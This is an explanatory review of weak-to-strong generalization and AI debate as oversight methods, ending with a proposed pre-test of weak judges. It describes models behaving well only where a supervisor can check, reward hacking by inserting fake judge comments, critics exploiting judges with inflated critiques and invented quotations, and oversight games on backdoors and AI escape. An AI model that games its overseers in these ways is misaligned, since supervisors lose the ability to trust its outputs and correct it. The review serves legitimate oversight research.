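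In one mathematical model, the correct label depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space. The teacher has found a direction that is roughly right but has a systematic error. The model represents pretraining with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is near the correct one, training on the teacher's labels brings the student closer to the correct direction than the teacher is, until errors in the labels stop further progress. If the student starts from a random direction and the task is hard enough, it learns nothing useful, even from correct labels. The proof guarantees success only when the student starts within a small angle of the correct direction, and that limit ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees across three example functions. In simulations, students succeeded from as far away as about 50 degrees.

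The next experiment used real language models at different stages of pretraining. The students were 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the teachers were one-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was to predict which answers people found more helpful or less harmful. Roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia failed to beat the teacher. Later ones improved and then levelled off, with some fluctuation. Those 15 versions cover only about the first 3% of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved versions much more often at the start. The result supports the claim that pretraining is necessary, but on this task a student needs little of it.

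Yao and colleagues also found that a student's success closely followed how well a linear classifier could read the right answer from the pretrained model (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data). This is less surprising because the students in these experiments were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen model. The result still suggests that anyone with some correct labels could fit such a classifier first, which takes little compute, to check whether a student is likely to succeed. The experiments cover only preferences, and Yao and colleagues name mathematical reasoning and programming as areas still to test.

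### Overfitting to weak labels

A student that has overtaken its teacher can get worse if training continues, because it overfits to the weak labels. The student first fits patterns shared by many items, where correct labels outnumber wrong ones, and then begins to memorize the exceptions, which include the teacher's mistakes. The 2023 experiments showed such a decline within a single pass through the data. Yao and colleagues showed it more clearly in 2025 by training GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, for more passes than usual on labels from GPT-2-Base, the smallest. The student's score eventually fell below its teacher's 90.95%. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues is one way to limit this overfitting, and removing doubtful labels before training is another.

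*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing doubtful labels can harm the student. The teachers answered each mathematics problem ten times, writing out their reasoning. The most common answer became the weak label, and the share of attempts that gave it became the confidence. If seven of ten attempts ended in 42, for example, the label was 42 with a confidence of 70%. Raising the minimum confidence for keeping a label made the remaining labels more accurate, but beyond a certain point the student got worse.

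Strict filtering left questions that were too easy. On the five-level difficulty scale of MATH, a set of competition problems, the average fell from 3.48 to 2.66. The share of counting and probability problems also fell, from 10.79% to 4.31%. A small model is unsure about hard questions, so a filter based on its confidence removes them, and the student gets little practice on the problems where its extra ability matters most. Filtering by agreement among several teachers carries the same risk.

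Shi and colleagues address this with a second stage. They train the student on the questions that passed the filter, then have it answer each discarded question ten times and keep the answers it gives consistently. They then train a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets. They also tested the method on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Student and test | Teacher | All weak labels | Filtered labels | Both stages | Strong ceiling |
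|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from moderate filtering. The second stage adds 0.8 points for Llama 3 on MATH, which is four questions out of 500, and the table shows the result for the best of several confidence thresholds. The second filter does seem to matter, because with a 60% threshold in the first stage, adding all of the student's new answers lowered the GSM8K score from 80.07% to 78.84%, while adding only the consistent ones raised it to 81.50%.

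Written reasoning was also essential. When the weak labels contained only final answers, the Llama 3 student scored 13.64% on GSM8K, below its teacher's 14.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that a student can learn useful steps from a solution that ends in the wrong answer, but only the error from a wrong answer by itself.

### Misleading cues and shared mistakes

Some errors are easy to copy even without long training, including those that come from spurious correlations. These are cues that often accompany the right answer without determining it, such as the word "incredible" in a film review. Hunter Lang and colleagues describe a student that sees each review only as a count of its words. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative one on "horrible" and none on anything else. It then fits every weak label perfectly, so it corrects none of the errors and has no basis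 for judging reviews that contain neither word. The SentenceBERT student had an advantage because it could not reproduce the rule as exactly.

More capable models aren't automatically safe from this. They can also detect individual words, and a cue that predicts the teacher's labels perfectly will always fit those labels better than the truth does. In an extreme case, the 2023 experiment that added the teacher's verdict to each question, the student's advantage almost disappeared. Regularization can help when copying the cue requires extreme weights. More varied data helps only if the teacher correctly labels some items where the cue would give the wrong answer.

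Correction also fails when teacher and student make the same mistakes for reasons of their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance given their accuracies:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

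If two models are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. The more similar the two models were before training, the less the student improved (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. With the accuracy gap held constant, it weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant.

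Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that only one of the teacher and the ceiling model got right. When only the ceiling model was right, students were correct 71.9% of the time, so they did not simply copy the teacher. When only the teacher was right, students were correct 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Chance could explain part of this, since on a yes-or-no question a student that disagrees with the ceiling model's wrong answer must be right. But if their explanation is right, the usual ceiling is too low. It averaged 86.3%, whereas a student that combined everything the teacher and the ceiling model knew would have scored 89.2%.

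Similarity between models affects judging as well as labelling. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without seeing the correct answers, and all nine were more generous to models whose errors resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

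Among 130 public models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, strong students will gain less from other models' labels, and their remaining errors will be harder for any model to detect. The evidence is a correlation, though, and nobody has made models less alike without also changing how capable they are.

### Good behaviour only where the teacher can check

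In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for a more worrying pattern they call weak-to-strong deception, in which a student behaves well on questions its teacher understands and badly on questions that only the student understands.

In their reward-model experiments, small GPT-2 models taught larger GPT-2 and OPT models to prefer harmless answers, using 4,000 weakly labelled pairs. Two versions of the experiment added a second goal. In one, whenever the student preferred the harmful answer, the loss strengthened that preference. In the other, the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpful answers, which can conflict with harmlessness. A comparison student trained on harmlessness alone.

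The researchers counted an item as known to a model if a version of that model trained on correct labels was at least 75% confident in the right answer. They then took the items that the comparison student got right and the conflicted student got wrong. The deception score is the share of these items that the strong model knew and the teacher did not. If the second goal causes 200 new errors, and 60 of them are on items that only the strong model knew, the score is 30%.

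Such errors appeared in almost every experiment, and the score rose as the capability gap widened. Yang and colleagues also saw this pattern when they trained text-generating models, up to Llama 3 70B, directly on preferences. Putting an intermediate model between teacher and student only partly reduced the problem.

"Deception" is a strong word for this, because the score records where the errors fall, and a student can produce that pattern without representing what its teacher can check. In the first version, the extra loss had a weight of 0.5. Suppose the weak label gives the harmless answer a probability t and the student's prediction has fallen below 0.5. The prediction that minimizes the combined loss on that item is t/1.5, which is below 0.5 whenever t is below 0.75. A harmful prediction can therefore persist wherever the teacher was less than 75% confident, while a more confident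 label moves it back above 0.5. The paper uses the same 75% threshold to decide what the teacher knows.

This arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues report the same pattern for other thresholds and for the helpfulness version, although uncertain labels should be easier to override there too. Shi and colleagues cite the finding as a case of strong models overfitting to noisy labels. The rise with the capability gap also needs careful interpretation, because a stronger student knows more items that its teacher doesn't, so even random errors would fall on them more often. The errors are still a risk whatever their cause, because a supervisor who checks only familiar questions will miss them.

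### What to inspect in practice

Overall agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to whether a student is copying. Consider a teacher that is right on 700 of 1,000 test questions, each with two possible answers, and two students that both agree with it on 800:

| | Teacher's errors corrected | Teacher's right answers lost | Student's accuracy | Agreement where the teacher is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
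| Student A | 150 of 300 | 50 of 700 | 80% | 50% |
| Student B | 50 of 300 | 150 of 700 | 60% | 83% |

The last column matters most. Measuring it requires a sample of questions with reliable answers that neither model has trained on. It also requires a baseline, because some questions mislead every model. If the ceiling model gives the teacher's wrong answer 40% of the time, most of Student A's 50% probably reflects shared mistakes rather than copying. Splitting the sample by the teacher's confidence would also show whether the student's errors are concentrated where the teacher is unsure, as they were in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

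A single score at the end of training can hide an earlier peak, so developers should take these measurements at regular intervals. Agreement with the training labels usually rises throughout, whether the student is learning the task or memorizing mistakes. The student is overfitting when its accuracy on the test questions falls and its agreement with the teacher's wrong answers rises. Keeping the version with the highest test accuracy would mean tuning against correct labels, so a fairer method is to fix the number of training steps in advance, using a different task that has correct labels.

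## Checking whether a weak judge can use a debate

A student corrects only some of its teacher's mistakes, so it also makes sense to help the teacher make fewer, and debate is one way to do that. Whether debate improves a weak judge's decisions depends on the judge, the debaters and the task. A developer can check this before training anything.

### The original game and its premise

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training game. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which copy gave the most true, useful information. Only one copy can win, and training makes both better at winning. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

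In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to check how long an expedited passport takes instead of comparing everything about the two places. If both sides argue as well as possible, the line of argument they follow is evidence about all the others they could have followed.

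Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and also how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob picks out a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle a very large class of problems through debate. They present this result only as an analogy for debates judged by people.

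Debate rests on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. In their small experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. However, unlike debaters who use words, the programs could not lie about what a pixel looked like.

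*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a reason to take the premise seriously without assuming it is true. In the study, models tried to persuade people with nobody arguing against them. Falsehoods persuaded people who were unsure of the answer as well as truths did, and did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. A weak judge is by definition often unsure, so the opposing debater has to protect it from falsehoods.

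### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

A debater may know that an opponent's argument is wrong but be unable to say where. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, which came up in their debates between people. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of which must be false. Suppose there are 100 claims, one is false, and neither side can tell which. If the honest debater has to pick one to challenge, it has a 99% chance of picking a true one and losing.

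*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the honest debater has to do. The prover, Alice, still breaks the question into claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she can't find a bad estimate, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can compete with Alice on average without much more computation than she uses, even when her argument is obfuscated.

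This also makes some correct arguments lose. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. Alice must therefore find an argument that holds up despite small doubts about its parts, a condition called stability. In code review, for example, she could supply many overlapping tests so that no single one is decisive. Stability is hard to define correctly, and an error in an earlier preprint's definition invalidated that version's main theorem. The corrected theorem applies to idealized players, and the experiments below all use simpler protocols.

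### Five protocols

| Protocol | Speakers | Who chooses the side |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided debate | Two | The experimenter assigns opposite answers |
| Consultancy | One | The experimenter, who assigns the wrong answer half the time |
| Open consultancy | One | The speaker |
| Open debate | Two | The first speaker; the second has to disagree |
| Proposer-critic debate | Two | Both; the critic may agree with the proposer |

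The two best-known studies of debate between language models are Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Both ran two-sided debates in roughly this way:

1. The experimenter takes a question with two possible answers and assigns one to each debater.
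2. The debaters write their opening arguments at the same time. They can reason privately first.
3. Each reads the other's argument and writes a new one, usually until there have been three rounds.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and picks an answer.

In consultancy, a single model argues for its assigned answer, and the judge can ask it questions between rounds. The experimenter runs each question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once defending the wrong one. In proposer-critic debate, the proposer solves the problem, then the critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. Both can then write rebuttals, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct.

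Model judges tend to favour longer arguments, and some favour the side shown first or the side shown second. To counter this, Khan and colleagues limited the number of words and showed each debate to the model judges in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that randomizing the order was enough, so each debate needs to be judged only once. A three-round debate still needs six speeches and a verdict for each question, while a single critique needs one speech and a verdict. Writing several drafts of each speech and keeping the most persuasive, as in both studies, requires more computation for each extra draft.

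### How hidden text and forced lying inflate the results

Khan and colleagues asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. After a debate, model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. They scored 48% and 60% without help, and 54% and 78% with consultancy. When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

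These were the first strongly encouraging results for debate between language models, but the judges were able to understand the story and just didn't have access to it. A debater could make up for that by quoting the right passage. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, much better than with a debate. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

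Kenton and colleagues tested how much the benefit of debate depended on the hidden text, using nine tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four different models as judges. On tasks with a hidden article, debate again helped every judge except the weakest, though giving the judge the article worked better. On text tasks with nothing hidden, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, debate helped less or not at all. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not statistically significant. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself.

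Debate still beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge that believes everything it hears then scores exactly 50%. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen, the consultant was right on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. The same gullible judge would score 84% there, though it is no better at judging. Whether a judge's score of 75% in debate beats consultancy therefore depends on which figure it is compared with.

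Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy. But open consultancy's high accuracy can be misleading, because Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges caught many more of the wrong answers, although they also rejected some right ones. That is usually better for training, because a student rewarded for wrong answers will learn to produce more of them.

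### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without either of these advantages. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model had to defend an answer it had judged wrong. The paper compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

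They scored judges by macro-F1, because a judge that approves everything can still have high accuracy. F1 combines the share of the judge's approvals that were correct with the share of correct answers it approved. Macro-F1 is the average of this and the equivalent figure for rejections. If a judge approves all 100 answers and 60 are correct, its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, the average of 0.75 for approvals and zero for rejections.

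The table gives the percentage-point gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic. The last two columns show how often the judge worked something out for itself instead of just summarizing the arguments.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
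| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not, though the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about three to five points. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers less often (by 7 to 10 percentage points) and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For example, a critic could show them a test case that made the program fail. A second consultant defending its own answer did not have this effect in the two Qwen pairings where the researchers tried it.

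Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs two things. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough. Second, the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. The gpt-oss judge usually stopped checking once there was a critic to summarize.

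Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more than the other. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that the successful pairings were the most capable ones overall.

There is also some doubt about how much the successful judges checked. The figures in the table cover only correct verdicts. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since a critic makes more mistakes on hard ones. Judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. But the researchers think the judges were probably just approving whatever the critic said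 much of the time. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, which is what copying would produce.

### How the baseline changes the gain

Elasky and colleagues reran the first pairing with a stronger judge and with a simpler prompt, keeping the same debaters. The table shows macro-F1 on the programming problems.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
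|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

Debate scored nearly the same every time, and almost all of the change was in consultancy. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and work through an example of its own. Without a critic, this seems to have made the smaller judge reject too many correct answers. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that hurt the baseline. The last gain in the table isn't statistically significant. The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, though, partly because the judge more often produced verdicts in a format the software couldn't read.

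The follow-up post adds three pairings on mathematics problems and reports gains over consultancy on five of the eight pairings in total. The mathematics results also show that comparing debate only with consultancy can overstate debate's benefit. For gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when it saw the answer with no arguments. Debate therefore beat consultancy only because the consultant had made the judge worse. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate led consultancy by about 15 points but led the judge without arguments by only five.

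A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose approvals and rejections are more evenly balanced, so debate might score better without being more informative. The researchers replied that ordinary accuracy rose by about 11 points in both puzzle pairings and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing on code. This answers the objection for those cases. On mathematics, the same Qwen pairing gained only 2.5 points of accuracy.

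The same commenter argued that this is a more elaborate way of grading rather than adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree. That seems right. The experiments show what a judge can do with a critic that is trying to be accurate, but they provide little evidence about a critic that is trying to win.

### Training with debate

When a critic's reward depends on the judge's verdicts, the critic learns to win the debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics using only the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the ordinary version, the model writes a solution and its reward is the share of eight verdicts that approve it. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, whose reward is one minus the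 solver's. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training updates the model in both roles but never changes the judge.

In ordinary training, the model soon began reward hacking, which means exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in nearly every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

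Debate prevented most of this. The judge's verdicts continued to track the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. The peak itself was only about two points higher:

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap, but they measure the gap from the accuracy reached by ordinary training with the judge, without debate. Burns and colleagues' PGR measures it from the judge's own accuracy, which was 66.7% here. On that basis, PGR would be about 0.56 without debate and 0.76 with it. The more useful result is that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

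The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 50–150 words. They think debate training normally leads to judge hacking without some restriction of this kind. The limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Even with the limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions eventually stopped doing so because it received more reward for objecting. The results come from four debate runs and three ordinary ones, all on one kind of problem. Kenton and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Wells and others in which debate training improved accuracy but made judge hacking worse.

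### Whether more rounds help

In the experiments without training, extra rounds of debate did not measurably help. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in 2024 between one round and three. Where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' paper, the whole gain came from the critic's first statement. Removing every rebuttal left macro-F1 statistically unchanged, and the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the answers.

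The training study found one exception when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. This judge's verdicts got worse quickly when it judged alone, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the solver could also reply to the critic. Allowing the reply made the student nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critic. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

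These findings are compatible. Elasky and colleagues measured single verdicts on arguments from models that had no incentive to mislead the judge, so a rebuttal had little to correct. In the training study, the critic facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. A reply could expose this, and a judge that couldn't do the mathematics itself needed that help more. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The replies were also flawed, often relying on bold type, capital letters and accusations.

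### Wider capability gaps

All these judges were fairly close in ability to the models they judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows. They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning. They measured models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, then had the models play four games. In each game, a supervisor tried to beat another model, for instance by finding a hidden flaw in its code.

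| Game | Estimated success when the other model is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden enemy in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is far above those of the other games, but barely better than chance. A judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, as Engels and colleagues point out, while random play almost never wins the other games. These rates are projections from fitted curves, and they already assume the best use of intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. Success generally falls further as the gap between the weak and strong models widens.

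The results for individual debates are more encouraging. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. But the reruns with a stronger Qwen judge suggest that a very capable judge may not need the debate. Debate seems to be most useful to a judge that is weak enough to need help and strong enough to check the debaters' arguments, and a developer has to test whether a particular judge is in that range.

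### A pre-test

The test needs a few hundred questions similar to the ones the judge will face, with answers that are reliably known. The strong model answers them, and the developer picks equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A judge that approves everything then scores 50%, so ordinary accuracy is a fair measure. The judge should see exactly what it will see in real use.

Reliable answer labels matter more here than in most tests. In earlier experiments by Elasky and colleagues on a popular coding benchmark, judges approved 90% of the answers labelled wrong after a debate and 30% without one. The researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, which had marked valid programs as wrong.

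The developer then takes three measurements on the same answers:

1. The judge alone sees the question and the answer and decides whether the answer is correct.
2. The critic alone does the same.
3. The judge decides again after reading one critique.

Here are four invented results, each from 400 answers:

| Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with critic | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 82% | 79% | Continue to the checks below |
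| 65% | 66% | 65% | Look for a better critic |
| 65% | 82% | 67% | Change the judge or its prompt |
| 84% | 86% | 85% | Use the judge alone |

Suppose that in the first row the critique corrects 80 of the judge's mistakes and causes 24 new ones. The judge then gets 56 more answers right, a gain of 14 points with a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two-point gain in the third row could easily be due to chance.

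The next check is whether the judge is just copying the critic. The critic is right on 328 of the 400 answers and wrong on 72. Two judges could both reach 79% in different ways:

| | Right when the critic is right | Right when the critic is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 300 of 328 | 16 of 72 | 316 |
| Judge B | 280 of 328 | 36 of 72 | 316 |

Judge B is the better choice because it depends less on the critic. If a later critic were right only 60% of the time and the judges responded in the same way, Judge A's accuracy would fall to about 64%, slightly worse than with no critic, while Judge B's would be about 71%. The developer should also check the judge's accuracy alone on those 72 answers, since they may simply be hard.

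If the developer plans to train on the verdicts, the judge should also be tested with a critic that attacks every answer, since training may well produce one. Suppose the judge alone approves 140 of the 200 correct answers and rejects 120 of the 200 wrong ones, for 65% accuracy. With the hostile critic, it approves only 90 of the correct answers but rejects 180 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy rises to 67.5%, but it now rejects 110 correct answers instead of 60. The judge has become more suspicious without becoming much better at telling right from wrong, and a student trained on its verdicts would often lose reward for correct answers. In that case, it is worth testing whether a reply from the proposer helps. Otherwise, the developer can start with one critique, which takes less compute.

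A good result applies only to the arguments the judge has seen so far. Training changes the student's arguments, so the developer should repeat the test periodically with new answers and critiques from the current student. If the student's reward rises while the judge's accuracy on the test falls, the student is learning to exploit the judge.

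## Using debate to produce training labels

The judges discussed so far read an argument and gave a verdict without any further training. A developer can also train the weak teacher on debates before it labels anything. Lang and colleagues fine-tuned small models to answer questions after reading a strong model's debate, then trained the strong model on the small models' answers. Kenton and colleagues name the training of the weak model as the key difference from their own training study, in which the judge stays fixed and any gain in its accuracy has to come from the debate.

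Debate produced the best student on all four datasets Lang and colleagues tried. But it improved accuracy by only about one percentage point or less, and a single debate per question contributed very little of that gain.

### The pipeline

The experiment follows the 2023 design, with up to 20,000 items from each dataset, split in half. The weak teachers are copies of Qwen-7B and the strong model is Qwen-14B. Lang and colleagues decided against GPT-2 teachers because they thought such small models could not make use of a strong model's arguments. The procedure is as follows:

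1. Two copies of Qwen-14B debate each item. One has to argue that the proposed answer is correct and the other that it is incorrect. The first speaks, the second replies and lists flaws in the argument, and the first answers the criticism.
2. The researchers repeat this with different random seeds until every item has four transcripts.
3. Four Qwen-7B teachers train on the first half of the items, using correct labels. Each teacher reads the item followed by its own version of the debate.
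4. The four teachers label the second half, again with debates to read. The weak label is the average of their probabilities, so 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 become a label of 0.7.
5. Qwen-14B trains on these labels.

In every debate, one side defends a wrong answer. A teacher trained on correct labels can learn which kinds of argument tend to accompany right answers, whereas a judge that works only from a prompt must have learned this already.

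The paper describes adding debate transcripts only to the teachers' inputs, so the trained student can apparently answer new questions without a debate. This differs from Jan Leike's proposal in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, where the strong model learns to judge new debates.

### One point of accuracy

Lang and colleagues compared their method with plain fine-tuning on one teacher's labels, with the auxiliary confidence loss, and with a related "product loss", which trains the student towards the weak label multiplied by the student's own prediction. Besides SciQ, they used BoolQ and CosmosQA, which test reading comprehension, and AnthropicHH, a record of which answers people preferred. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGR in brackets.

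| Dataset | Plain 7B teacher | Student, plain fine-tuning | Student, confidence loss | Student, product loss | Student, four debates | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 (44.1) | 91.4 (41.2) | 91.6 (47.1) | 92.6 (76.5) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 (51.3) | 88.2 (56.4) | 88.1 (53.8) | 88.7 (69.2) | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 (30.4) | 87.9 (17.4) | 88.1 (26.1) | 88.8 (56.5) | 89.8 |
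| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 (35.0) | 49.5 (35.0) | 49.2 (20.0) | 50.2 (70.0) | 50.8 |

The PGR figures make debate's gains look much larger than the accuracies do. On SciQ, debate raises PGR from 44.1% to 76.5%, but accuracy only rises from 91.5% to 92.6%. The teacher and the ceiling are 3.4 points apart, so each point of accuracy adds 29 points of PGR. On a test of 1,000 questions, the 1.1-point gain would be 11 more correct answers. The accuracy gains over plain fine-tuning on BoolQ and CosmosQA are 0.7 and 0.6 points. The paper's table has no error bars, and the standard error of a score near 92% on 1,000 questions is about 0.9 points.

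The AnthropicHH row is best ignored because neither the teacher nor the large model trained on correct labels learned the task to any useful degree. Guessing scores 50% on a balanced two-way task, and the two models scored 48.8% and 50.8%. A student that guessed at random would have a PGR of about 60%, and the 70% that Lang and colleagues report is only 0.2 points of accuracy better. The yes-or-no format may explain the low scores, since people produced the original labels by comparing two answers and the model sees only one at a time.

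Debate came first on all three remaining datasets. If the four training methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about one time in 64. The SciQ result may be slightly inflated, because the number of teachers and the debate length that Lang and colleagues used are the ones that scored best on the SciQ test data. The improvement is probably real, but it is small.

### Where the improvement comes from

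Lang and colleagues also trained students with parts of the method removed. These results show how much each part adds:

| Teachers | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, no debate | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| One, with a debate | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Four, all reading the same debate | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Four, each reading a different debate | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 |

Giving one teacher a debate adds 0.2 points on each dataset. On SciQ, this raises PGR from 44.1% with plain fine-tuning to 50.0%. Averaging four teachers that read the same debate adds almost nothing. Giving each teacher a different debate produces the largest gain, a further 0.4 to 0.8 points.

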